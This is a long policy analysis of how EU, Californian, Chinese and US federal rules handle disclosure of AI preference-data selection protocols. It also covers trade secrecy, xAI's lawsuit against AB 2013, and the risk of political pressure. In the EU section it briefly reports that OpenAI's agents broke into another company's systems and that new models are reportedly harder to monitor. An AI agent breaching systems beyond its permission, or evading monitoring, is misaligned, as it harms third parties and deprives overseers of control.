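The entries in the first column are the strongest, because it would be odd for a developer to explain how it selected its data without mentioning the rule it used. The middle column is weaker, because customers are entitled only to a general description of curation, and the form's examples are steps like removing advertisements.

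The AI Office also isn't limited to the form, because the Act lets the Commission request further information it needs to assess whether a developer complies. An official who read that a developer had filtered out unsafe answers could ask how often raters had still compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, but would have to think of the question first.

### Trade secrets

A developer can't refuse the AI Office's request for information just because the answer contains a trade secret, but the officials who receive the answer must keep it confidential. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to request only what is strictly necessary, protect it against hackers, and delete it when they no longer need it. Customers have a weaker claim to information, because the duty to inform them is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

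Information counts as a trade secret in the EU if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, doubt that most large training datasets meet this test, because they are largely public material. They think a developer's "recipe" for selecting data is more likely to meet it. Their example is a developer's instructions to a web crawler, but a rule for pairing outputs seems to fit at least as well. Private datasets that people have labeled for a specialized purpose may also qualify, so preference data could be a trade secret even when most other training data isn't.

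Margoni and King also argue that revealing which data a developer selected seldom reveals how the developer selected it, because many methods could lead to similar data. By the same reasoning, a developer could report that 60% of its answer sets included a traditional answer without revealing how it achieved that. The argument is weaker for full datasets, since Hu and colleagues worked out from preference data what the selection had favored.

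Developers have an incentive to call almost anything confidential. In a data protection case involving the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required a case-by-case review. Margoni and King want to apply the same approach to the AI Act. A developer would have to show why a detail must stay secret, and an independent authority would decide and record its reasons. They think the Commission's template leaves too much to developers and could produce summaries that look transparent but that nobody can verify.

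Their proposal would do less for pairing rules than for datasets. The template doesn't require developers to publish their pairing rules, so they never have to make a secrecy claim that an authority could review.

Confidential information could also reach a competitor if the European Commission used it as evidence in a case against that competitor. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) deals with this by letting only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted files. They can't work for the accused company, and they must tell the Commission if that company or another in the same market hires them within three years of the investigation. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes similar "confidentiality rings" already used in European competition law.

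### The exemption for open models

Developers of open models don't have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information about its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and write the public summary.

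Developers can qualify for the open-source exemption without publishing any training data. This makes sense if the aim is to help people build on a model, because they can download and test it. But the model's parameters don't show which outputs raters compared. For a small open model, the Act therefore drops the requirement to produce the documents most likely to describe the selection protocol. It still requires the public summary, but that omits most of the protocol. The Allen Institute for AI voluntarily publishes far more about its Olmo models.

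The rules also leave a gap when a company retrains someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, the company generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Preference training normally takes far less, so a company could download an open model, train it on 50,000 comparisons between secular answers, and release the result without having to document those comparisons under these rules.

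### The position in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €40 billion could therefore be fined €1.2 billion, even for filling in the public summary incorrectly.

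The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from the same year, postponed some rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It doesn't seem to have changed Article 53, because the Commission's consolidated text marks new passages and marks none in that article.

Developers of models released in the EU before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to publish a summary. Of the five 2025 models in the earlier comparison of documentation, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 came out before the 2025 cutoff, and only GPT-5 came out after it. Newer models from any of these companies need a summary on the day of release.

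By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Both must still meet the transparency duties and show the Commission in some other way that they do. Signing doesn't seem to make companies much more open about training. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

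The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) adds that the copyright and transparency requests were aimed particularly at companies that had skipped informal talks with the AI Office or hadn't published a summary.

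According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are reasonable priorities after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. None of the reported questions are about preference data, though the Commission hasn't published the requests.

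The Commission could demand more access than OpenAI has offered its outside assessors. Under the July 2026 regulation, it can require the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to source code and model parameters, and can have the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors looked at. The regulation concerns access to the model and doesn't specifically mention training data. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the past year. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, two of the groups with the most experience inside these companies.

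For now, the AI Office mostly has to rely on what developers write about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three policy organizations and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell call on the EU to build the capacity to check such claims. Their examples are computing power and test results, which inspectors can measure again. A selection protocol is harder to check without the developer's own records. An engineer who knew why a developer had discarded certain pairs could report it through the whistleblower channel that the AI Office has opened.

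## California's training-data law and the trade-secret challenge

In the EU, developers can give regulators most details about training in confidence, but California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires them to describe their training data on their own websites. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law three days before it took effect on January 1, 2026, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose very little about preference data, but the lawsuit gives some idea of how American courts might treat a law that required more.

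### What AB 2013 requires

The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or who materially changes one, for example by fine-tuning it. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no general exemption for small companies or open models. In one respect the law goes further than the EU's rules. If a company used 50,000 comparisons to retrain someone else's open model, and this materially changed the model, California's law would require the company to document the comparisons, but the EU's rules generally wouldn't.

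Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items. According to the full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, training includes fine-tuning and testing, so a developer would struggle to argue that preference data doesn't count. Six of the items could reveal something about the comparisons:

| What developers must describe | A brief answer for preference data | What that answer leaves out |
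|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | "A vendor collected ratings for us" | Which models wrote the outputs |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | "They make the model more helpful" | Which preferences the developer tried to measure |
| Number of data points | "One to ten million" | How many pairs differed in accuracy |
| Types of labels | "Preferred and not preferred" | What the developer told raters to prefer |
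| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "We filter data to improve quality" | Which pairs the developer discarded |
| Use of synthetic data generation | "Yes" | The temperature and the generation instructions |

The law requires developers to describe the general characteristics of unlabeled data, such as web pages, but for labeled data it defines "types of data points" as the types of labels. NVIDIA could therefore satisfy this part of the law for HelpSteer3 by reporting that raters used a six-step scale, without describing the answers they rated.

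The item on processing comes closest to covering discarded pairs. But Meta could truthfully say that it filtered the Llama 2 safety data to improve safety, without revealing that it had overruled its raters. The item probably doesn't cover the pairing rule, because a developer pairs the outputs before there is a dataset to process.

The other six items concern intellectual property, personal information, consumer information, purchases and dates. If a developer collected all its comparisons in 2024 and began training the model in 2026, the dates would show that raters can't have been judging that model's own outputs. But readers could only work this out if the developer dated its preference data separately, which the law may not require. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators replaced a requirement to describe "each dataset" with the high-level summary because they recognized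 that a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary. The firm thinks that a single collective summary arguably goes against the law's purpose. Preference data would be especially easy to overlook in such a summary.

### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. It mentions human feedback once, in a list of sources that includes information "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Readers can't tell whether the trainers compared outputs, wrote examples or did both. OpenAI says only that it processes the data with various techniques to make its models perform better and more accurately. It refers readers to its system cards for more information, but Chalkidis found no description in the documents on GPT-5 of how outputs were chosen for raters.

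Anthropic's notice is longer and, according to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, lists "human preference data" as one of four types of data. A separate notice about personal data is more informative. In it, Anthropic explains that the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers judge them on criteria such as "quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy". Taken literally, this means that at least some of Anthropic's preference data is on-policy. It also means that reviewers are supposed to consider accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they ever compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one.

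xAI posted a notice the day after it sued. Popular AI reports that it names similarly broad groups of data, including public internet data and third-party material. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets that the company commissioned, which could include ratings from a vendor. To explain how its data serves the system's purpose, Inflection AI refers to its mission of combining emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence". That answer would fit almost any dataset.

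Whether Google had posted a notice by mid-January is less clear. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, discusses only the notices from OpenAI and Anthropic and refers to a lack of documentation from other developers. But it missed the notices from xAI and Inflection, so it could have missed one from Google too.

Johnston argues that Anthropic's notice fails to meet even the letter of the law. For example, Anthropic says its models train on "billions of tokens", while Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Anthropic also refers readers to its system cards to find out when it collected public data, but Johnston couldn't find this in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's notice may be better than those of its peers.

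As Popular AI points out, such notices might at least give an illustrator a source and a date range for investigating whether a company trained on their drawings. They are less informative for someone interested in a chatbot's values. OpenAI's and Anthropic's notices would read the same whether the companies had shown raters only secular replies to grieving users or an even mix of secular and religious ones.

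Johnston suggests that the law may also have been meant to make companies examine their own data. This could help with preference data, because a developer that had to report how often raters' options differed in accuracy would first have to count those cases, and might find a gap it didn't know about. But a developer can write that human trainers provided some information without doing that count.

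California could demand more detail. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, but the state could enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The law requires a "high-level" summary of training data, a term that has no official definition yet.

### What makes information a trade secret

Suppose a developer spends a year testing 200 rules for pairing outputs and finds one that needs far fewer ratings than the others. It could try to patent the rule, which would mean publishing it in exchange for a temporary exclusive right, or it could keep the rule as a trade secret.

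American law, much like the EU's, protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer could limit access to the engineers who need the rule and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The results for the 199 rules that failed might also qualify, since they could save a rival a year of testing rules that don't work.

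If an engineer took the rule to a competitor, the developer could sue. xAI brought a trade-secret case against a former engineer in August 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). But the developer has no claim against a rival that discovers the same rule independently. If the developer publishes the rule, anyone can use it, and trade-secret protection is lost permanently, even if a court later strikes down the law that required disclosure. This is why xAI asked the court to suspend California's law before deciding the company's challenge to it.

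Developers would have more trouble claiming trade-secret protection for their rater instructions than for their pairing rules, because a court might not consider keeping instructions in an open folder, as Surge did, to be reasonable protection.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. It made three constitutional claims, and in January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. To get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

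xAI's first claim was that California was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. The claim depends heavily on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 passed in September 2024 but covers models released since January 2022, which helps xAI. A law that covered only data collected after it passed would be harder to challenge on this ground.

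xAI also argued that rivals would copy what they read. According to PPC Land, the complaint says that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire that dataset, and that xAI would do the same.

Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had written about the AI industry in general and acknowledged that many developers use overlapping datasets. It hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a company must describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

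The existing notices weaken the claim further. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic posted, xAI would have to explain why it can't comply in equally general terms. xAI described its own notice as revealing no trade secrets, though it argued that full compliance would require more. Accepting vaguer notices makes the law easier for California to defend against this claim, but it also means people learn less from the notices.

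xAI's second claim was that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts give the government more room to require factual statements about products, such as ingredient lists. Bernal concluded that the notices were probably commercial speech of this kind, because they help people decide which AI system to use. xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training data, which Bernal thought strained credulity. But the judge found little evidence yet on whether California was demanding more than it needed to, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

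xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague, partly because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

The ambiguity of "data point" is harder to dismiss for preference data. When an InstructGPT rater ranked nine outputs for a prompt, OpenAI could have counted one ranking, nine outputs or 36 pairs. The law allows developers to give ranges, but a reader comparing two companies could still be misled by a factor of 36 if they count differently. Legislators could fix this by adding a one-line definition.

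### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the trial court paused its own proceedings. The judges heard arguments on November 18, 2026. They hadn't issued a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, so AB 2013 remains in force.

Much of the appeal concerns how strictly judges should review the law under the First Amendment. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California along with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues for a lenient test named after a 1985 case, *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also calls for a relaxed standard. The main options are:

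| Test | What California would have to show | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, in the March ruling |
| *Zauderer*, for factual and uncontroversial statements | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology |

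California's lawyers say that the law requires only high-level facts and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. They argue that the information helps people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

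Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws, including future ones. A law requiring developers to disclose how they select the outputs that raters compare would then be at risk.

Requiring developers to disclose selection protocols would also raise a compelled-speech problem that AB 2013 mostly avoids. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology explains that the social media law forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects, whereas AB 2013 requires facts. In its brief, the group treats bias in AI as a technical flaw, as when a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes makes bad predictions for weekends.

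That comparison works for some preference data. It is a fact that bleach and vinegar make a dangerous gas, so a developer takes no political position by reporting how often raters saw a wrong answer. The comparison works less well for the reply to a grieving user. A developer can count the religious replies that raters saw, but there is no correct number to compare that count with. If California made every developer report its share of "traditional" and "secular" answers, xAI could plausibly object that the state was imposing its own categories on a moral dispute. A requirement to name the source models and describe the pairing rule would be easier to defend, as would one that let developers choose which differences to count.

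A ruling on another California law suggests that judges may accept some items in a disclosure law and reject others. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change. Source models are more like a company's own emissions, because the developer can report them from its records. An assessment of how a protocol influenced a model's values would be more like a forecast of financial risk. The analogy is loose, and the court could easily treat AI differently.

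### The case for keeping selection protocols secret

Finding a good selection protocol is expensive because developers have to generate outputs, pay for ratings and train models before they know whether a protocol works, and many attempts fail. Once someone describes the protocol, a rival can start using it the same day. A rival that learned about a dataset, as in xAI's example, would still have to buy it.

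The choice of pairs can also make a large difference to performance. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, the best pairing rule improved the reward model's score about 1.5 times as much as the worst rule that used the judge. A developer that matched the 40% saving Feng and colleagues achieved in one setup would save $200,000 on a small contract of $500,000. The largest developers presumably spend many times that.

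Leaving out the technical details doesn't always protect a trade secret, because some of the best ideas are simple. Anyone who hears that Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four diverse answers at once can try the method. If Meta had wanted to keep the method secret, even a vague public description would have revealed it.

Rivals could also learn from changes between successive notices. Suppose a developer reports using ten source models for one release and only its own model for the next, and the second release is much better. Competitors wouldn't know the exact settings, but they would have a good idea which experiment to run first. Developers who expected this might invest less in improving their protocols, or describe them so vaguely that nobody learned anything.

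### The case against secrecy

A secret protocol gives a developer an advantage only to the extent that it outperforms the published ones, and researchers have published a lot. Rivals already know about on-policy data and the conventional rule of pairing the highest-scoring output with the lowest. Melikidze et al. and Feng et al. published the rules behind their gains, so rivals can use those too.

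A developer that used the conventional rule couldn't meet Bernal's demand to distinguish its secret from general knowledge. A developer with a better rule could describe it to a judge in a sealed filing, which would at least show that the secret exists. Outsiders don't know how many developers have one. The large labs may be well ahead of published research, since they have more money and data than university researchers.

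A summary can also omit the parts that took the most work. A developer might write, "We scored outputs automatically and mostly paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones." A reader could infer from this that raters seldom compared a religious answer with an equally good secular one. To copy the method, a rival would still need to know how the developer scored the outputs, how far apart the scores had to be, and which exceptions it made.

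In the EU, a developer can keep even those details from rivals by disclosing them only to a regulator. AB 2013 has no such arrangement, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes. But another California AI law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from their public documents, and the state leaves them out of its own public reports.

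Reporting to the government might also be easier to defend under the First Amendment. Bernal distinguished laws that make companies address the public from those that make them report to an agency, and said the first kind generally faces strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit considered a law that requires drug manufacturers to report to an agency, which then publishes what isn't a trade secret. The court called such publications "notably commonplace". A similar law for AI would let someone other than the developer decide what had to stay secret, but it would also give the agency files that hackers and competitors would want.

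### Which details are worth the most

The lawyers defending AB 2013 compare its notices to ingredient labels and stress that developers don't have to identify proprietary algorithms. A pairing rule is closer to an algorithm than an ingredient, so their argument doesn't automatically extend to selection protocols. But a protocol contains many kinds of information, and rivals wouldn't value them all equally. Nobody seems to have measured their prices separately, so this ranking is a rough judgment based on what each detail would let someone do:

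| Detail | Use to a rival | Use to someone studying the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| The rated comparisons | Very high: ready to train on | Very high |
| Exact scoring method and thresholds | High: saves months of tests | Low |
| Results of failed experiments | High: avoids wasted effort | Low |
| Instructions used to generate outputs | High if the idea is new | High |
| Mix of prompts | Moderate: hints at what the developer wants to improve | Moderate |
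| General pairing rule | Low if conventional, high if new | High |
| Whether outputs came from the developer's own models | Low | High |
| Temperature | Low: easy to test | Low |
| How often options differed in accuracy or values | Low | Very high |
| Share of pairs discarded, with reasons | Low | Very high |

The exact settings are probably the most valuable information after the finished comparisons. Knowing that two outputs had to differ by 1.5 points on an internal scale might help an engineer at another lab a lot, but it would do little to help someone predict how a chatbot will behave.

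The last two rows are the opposite. If a developer reported that only 2% of its pairs set an accurate answer against an inaccurate one, readers would know not to attribute the model's answers about bleach to the raters. A rival could use that number in an advertisement, so a company might want to keep it private. But trade-secret law is meant to protect information that is valuable because it is secret, not to prevent embarrassment, and an unflattering statistic about old training data wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

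The generation instructions are the hardest to classify. If a developer disclosed that it told a model to write one answer that mentions faith and one that doesn't, readers would learn that raters probably had a real choice between them, but they would also learn the method. Zhang and colleagues have already published a version of this method, so a developer using theirs has little to protect. A developer with a much better instruction would have a stronger claim to secrecy, though it could still report how often the resulting sets included a religious answer.

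## Government review of values in China and in US procurement

California wants people to be able to compare AI systems, but some governments ask about training because they care what chatbots say about politics. China requires developers of any chatbot offered to the public to explain their rater instructions to officials. The US government asks vendors to show that their models are ideologically neutral, but only for models that federal agencies buy. Both examples help in judging the objection, separate from concerns about trade secrets, that officials who know how a company trains its model could press it to change the model's values.

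### China's rules for raters

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They also ban content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity and false information. Developers must prevent discrimination, including on the basis of faith, when they select training data.

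Article 8 requires developers to write clear and specific labeling rules, train the people who label data, and spot-check the results. Under Article 19, developers must explain those rules, the sources of their data, and how their algorithms work to the authorities on request. Officials must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential.

In April 2025 China issued two more detailed national standards, which took effect that November 1. Such standards are formally recommendations, but developers have a strong reason to follow the one on general safety, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), because it supports the government's registration and testing of chatbots. It lists 31 risks, eight of which fall under socialist values, including harm to the national image and threats to national unity. Others include discrimination, copyright infringement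 and danger to people's health.

The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), deals only with labeling. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry. It clearly covers preference data, which it defines as scores or rankings of different responses to the same prompt. These are its main requirements:

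| Stage | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Rater instructions | A goal, data format, method and quality measures, with separate rules for ordinary and safety data |
| Rater training | An exam on the law, the instructions and how to recognize risky content, repeated when the rules change significantly |
| Disagreements | An arbitrator makes the final decision and keeps a record |
| Checking | A reviewer approves every safety item, and the developer scraps a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail |
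| Corrections | A record of the original label, the new label and who made each |

An inspector with the correction records could count how often a developer overruled its raters. Nobody outside Meta could do this for the Llama 2 safety data.

Raters have little freedom when they judge safety data, because the preferred response can't contain any of the listed risks. If a rater prefers an answer that harms the national image, the developer has to correct the label or drop the comparison. As with Llama 2, the labels therefore reflect the rules rather than the raters' own views.

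### Which outputs Chinese raters compare

The annotation standard influences which prompts developers choose. It recommends at least 200 safety items for each main risk and a safety share of at least 3% of all labeled data. Covering 31 risks takes 6,200 items, and the 3% minimum raises the total above that only when a dataset has more than about 207,000 items. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), recommended a 30% share for fine-tuning data.

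Neither standard requires developers to record which models generated the candidate outputs, at what temperature, or by what rule the outputs were paired. The annotation standard calls for diverse data, but the only kind of diversity it describes is variety in wording and sentence structure. In the Meta study, answers that differed in wording often expressed the same values.

An appendix of examples is more relevant to how developers select outputs. One prompt asks how to download pirated software. The preferred response refuses and cites copyright law, and the rejected one offers download links. A developer that followed this example for the bleach question would pair a safe answer with a dangerous one, and could then measure whether raters prefer accuracy. But the standard doesn't require such a contrast, so a developer could meet the 200-item minimum with pairs of safe answers that differ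 only in warmth.

In another example, a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the preferred response in both the draft and the final version is a long description of it. The rejected response was a short, pleasant description in the draft, but in the final version it tells the user to visit Nanjing instead. By replacing only the rejected response, the drafters changed what the pair would teach a model, from mainly writing more to answering the question.

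### What Chinese officials and the public receive

In practice, developers submit their instructions before officials ask for them. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to registering algorithms and models, lists labeling rules among the key documents that a developer submits before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The developer also submits its blocked keywords, its test questions, and test accounts with and without its extra content filters, so officials can see how the model behaves without those filters.

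Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the developer revises the documents or adjusts the model based on the officials' feedback and reapplies. National officials then do their own review.

The general safety standard describes how such tests can work. Evaluators put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given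 the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

The public receives much less information, and none of it includes rater instructions. The government publishes a registration number for each approved model, and a separate registration of algorithms produces a short public description of how each algorithm works and what it is for. Under the general standard, developers should also tell users about a chatbot's limitations and summarize the models behind it.

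People can at least read the standards to find out what the Chinese government wants chatbots to avoid, though not always right away. In October 2025, six months after the annotation standard was issued, CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text.

### The US order on neutral AI

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that sets out two principles for AI bought by federal agencies. Models must be truthful, and they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can reveal such judgments by sharing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives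 before each conversation), specifications, test results or other documents.

The order bans only "intentionally" encoding judgments, so it doesn't cover many of the effects a selection protocol can have. For example, a chatbot might give grieving users only secular replies because its raters never saw a religious one. The developer may not have intended this or even noticed it, in which case the ban wouldn't apply, although users would get the same replies as if the developer had planned it.

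In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December, the White House budget office told agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs. System cards often summarize training, but they can do so without describing any comparisons by human raters, as the cards for recent models show.

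Agencies can ask for more if they need it. The guidance suggests six topics under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities":

- steps that affect how factual the outputs are
- system prompts
- the types of output that filters block
- attempts to provoke biased answers
- any training or development outside the United States
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations

None of these items mentions raters or preference data. The item on factual outputs is the most promising, because telling raters to prefer accurate answers is a step toward factual outputs. An agency could then ask whether raters ever saw an inaccurate answer. It might also learn where raters live from the item on foreign training, if it counts their work as part of development.

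Vendors can probably keep most technical details private. Vought tells agencies to avoid compelling disclosure of "sensitive technical data" where practicable. The guidance gives model weights (the model's parameters) as its example, but a developer could plausibly argue that a new pairing rule also qualifies. The argument would be harder to make for an instruction to put accuracy before warmth. Many agencies also buy models through resellers, which may not know how the developer trained them.

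The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Contract terms in 2026

In May 2026 the Department of Energy turned the guidance into a contract clause, published in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Under the heading "Pre- and post-training information", the clause lets the department ask about system prompts, safety policies, tests before release and monitoring afterward. Despite the heading, none of these items is about how the developer trained the model.

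The clause requires more disclosure from contractors that modify someone else's model. On request, they must describe any fine-tuning and explain how they expect it to affect the model's behavior and bias. A reseller that retrained an open model on raters' comparisons might therefore have to disclose more about its training than the company that built the original.

The clause also goes further than the executive order. By default, a model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", even if the developer didn't intend them to. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested in English favored secular-rational values, so on a broad reading of the clause, most chatbots would breach it. If the department identifies systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense, adjusting the model if necessary, or the department can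 withhold payment.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has moved more slowly. In March 2026 it published a draft clause that treated DEI as an "ideological dogma" and let the government suspend a system until the vendor resolved any problems, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports that, after requests from industry, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next contract update. A revised version added safeguards for disclosed information and trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA accepted comments on it until August 3.

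The Chinese and American rules give officials different information, but neither set expressly covers the choice of outputs:

| Information | Chinese officials | US agencies | Public, under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | Submitted before launch | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Which outputs raters compared | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| What the filters block | Submitted before launch | On request | Not required |
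| Results of tests for unwanted content | Submitted before launch | On request | Not required |
| Summary of how the model works | Submitted before launch | Usually in a system card or similar document | Brief summary in China |

### Does disclosure invite political pressure?

Chinese evaluators and American agencies can both test a model's outputs, so they can demand different answers without knowing how the developer trained the model. Their power comes from deciding whether a chatbot can launch in China or a vendor gets paid by the US government, and they would keep that power even if developers disclosed nothing about raters.

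Knowing more about training could still make government pressure more effective. Suppose an official dislikes a chatbot's answer to one political question. An official who has seen only the answer can demand a different one, and the developer might add a filter for that question. An official who has read the rater instructions could ask the developer to delete a criterion, and one who also knew the selection protocol could ask it to stop showing raters a certain kind of answer. Either change could alter replies to thousands of other questions and would be much harder for users to notice than a filter.

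The risk is greatest when the officials who receive the information also approve the product, as they do in China. The EU's AI Office also receives documents in confidence, but the documentation rules don't set a political standard for a model's answers.

Companies may also change their models before anyone asks. When Trump signed the order, Axios (2025) wrote that companies would have to weigh decisions about content against the administration's wishes, because the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer. A developer that expected officials to read its rater instructions might remove anything that could annoy them, and there would be no official demand to report.

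Publishing the same information wouldn't remove the pressure, since officials can read public documents too. If a developer announced that 15% of its answer sets included a religious reply, some politicians would call that too few and others too many. Governments with no legal right to the information could also apply pressure. This is a good reason to be careful with politically charged statistics, but a much weaker reason to hide how often raters compared accurate answers with inaccurate ones, because few politicians would push for inaccurate answers about dangers such as chlorine gas.

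### What secrecy hides

The main reply to this objection is that governments will press developers anyway, and secrecy keeps the public from finding out. Suppose officials privately tell a developer that its chatbot is too secular, and the developer raises the share of answer sets with a religious reply from 15% to 60%. Users might notice a change in tone but wouldn't know that raters were seeing different answers. If the developer published a dated protocol with each release, journalists and customers could spot the increase and ask about it.

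A protocol can reveal that a developer changed the comparisons, but not who asked for the change. Meta's researchers made a similar change just to make their data more informative. The public could tell research from political pressure only if it also had a record of what governments had requested.

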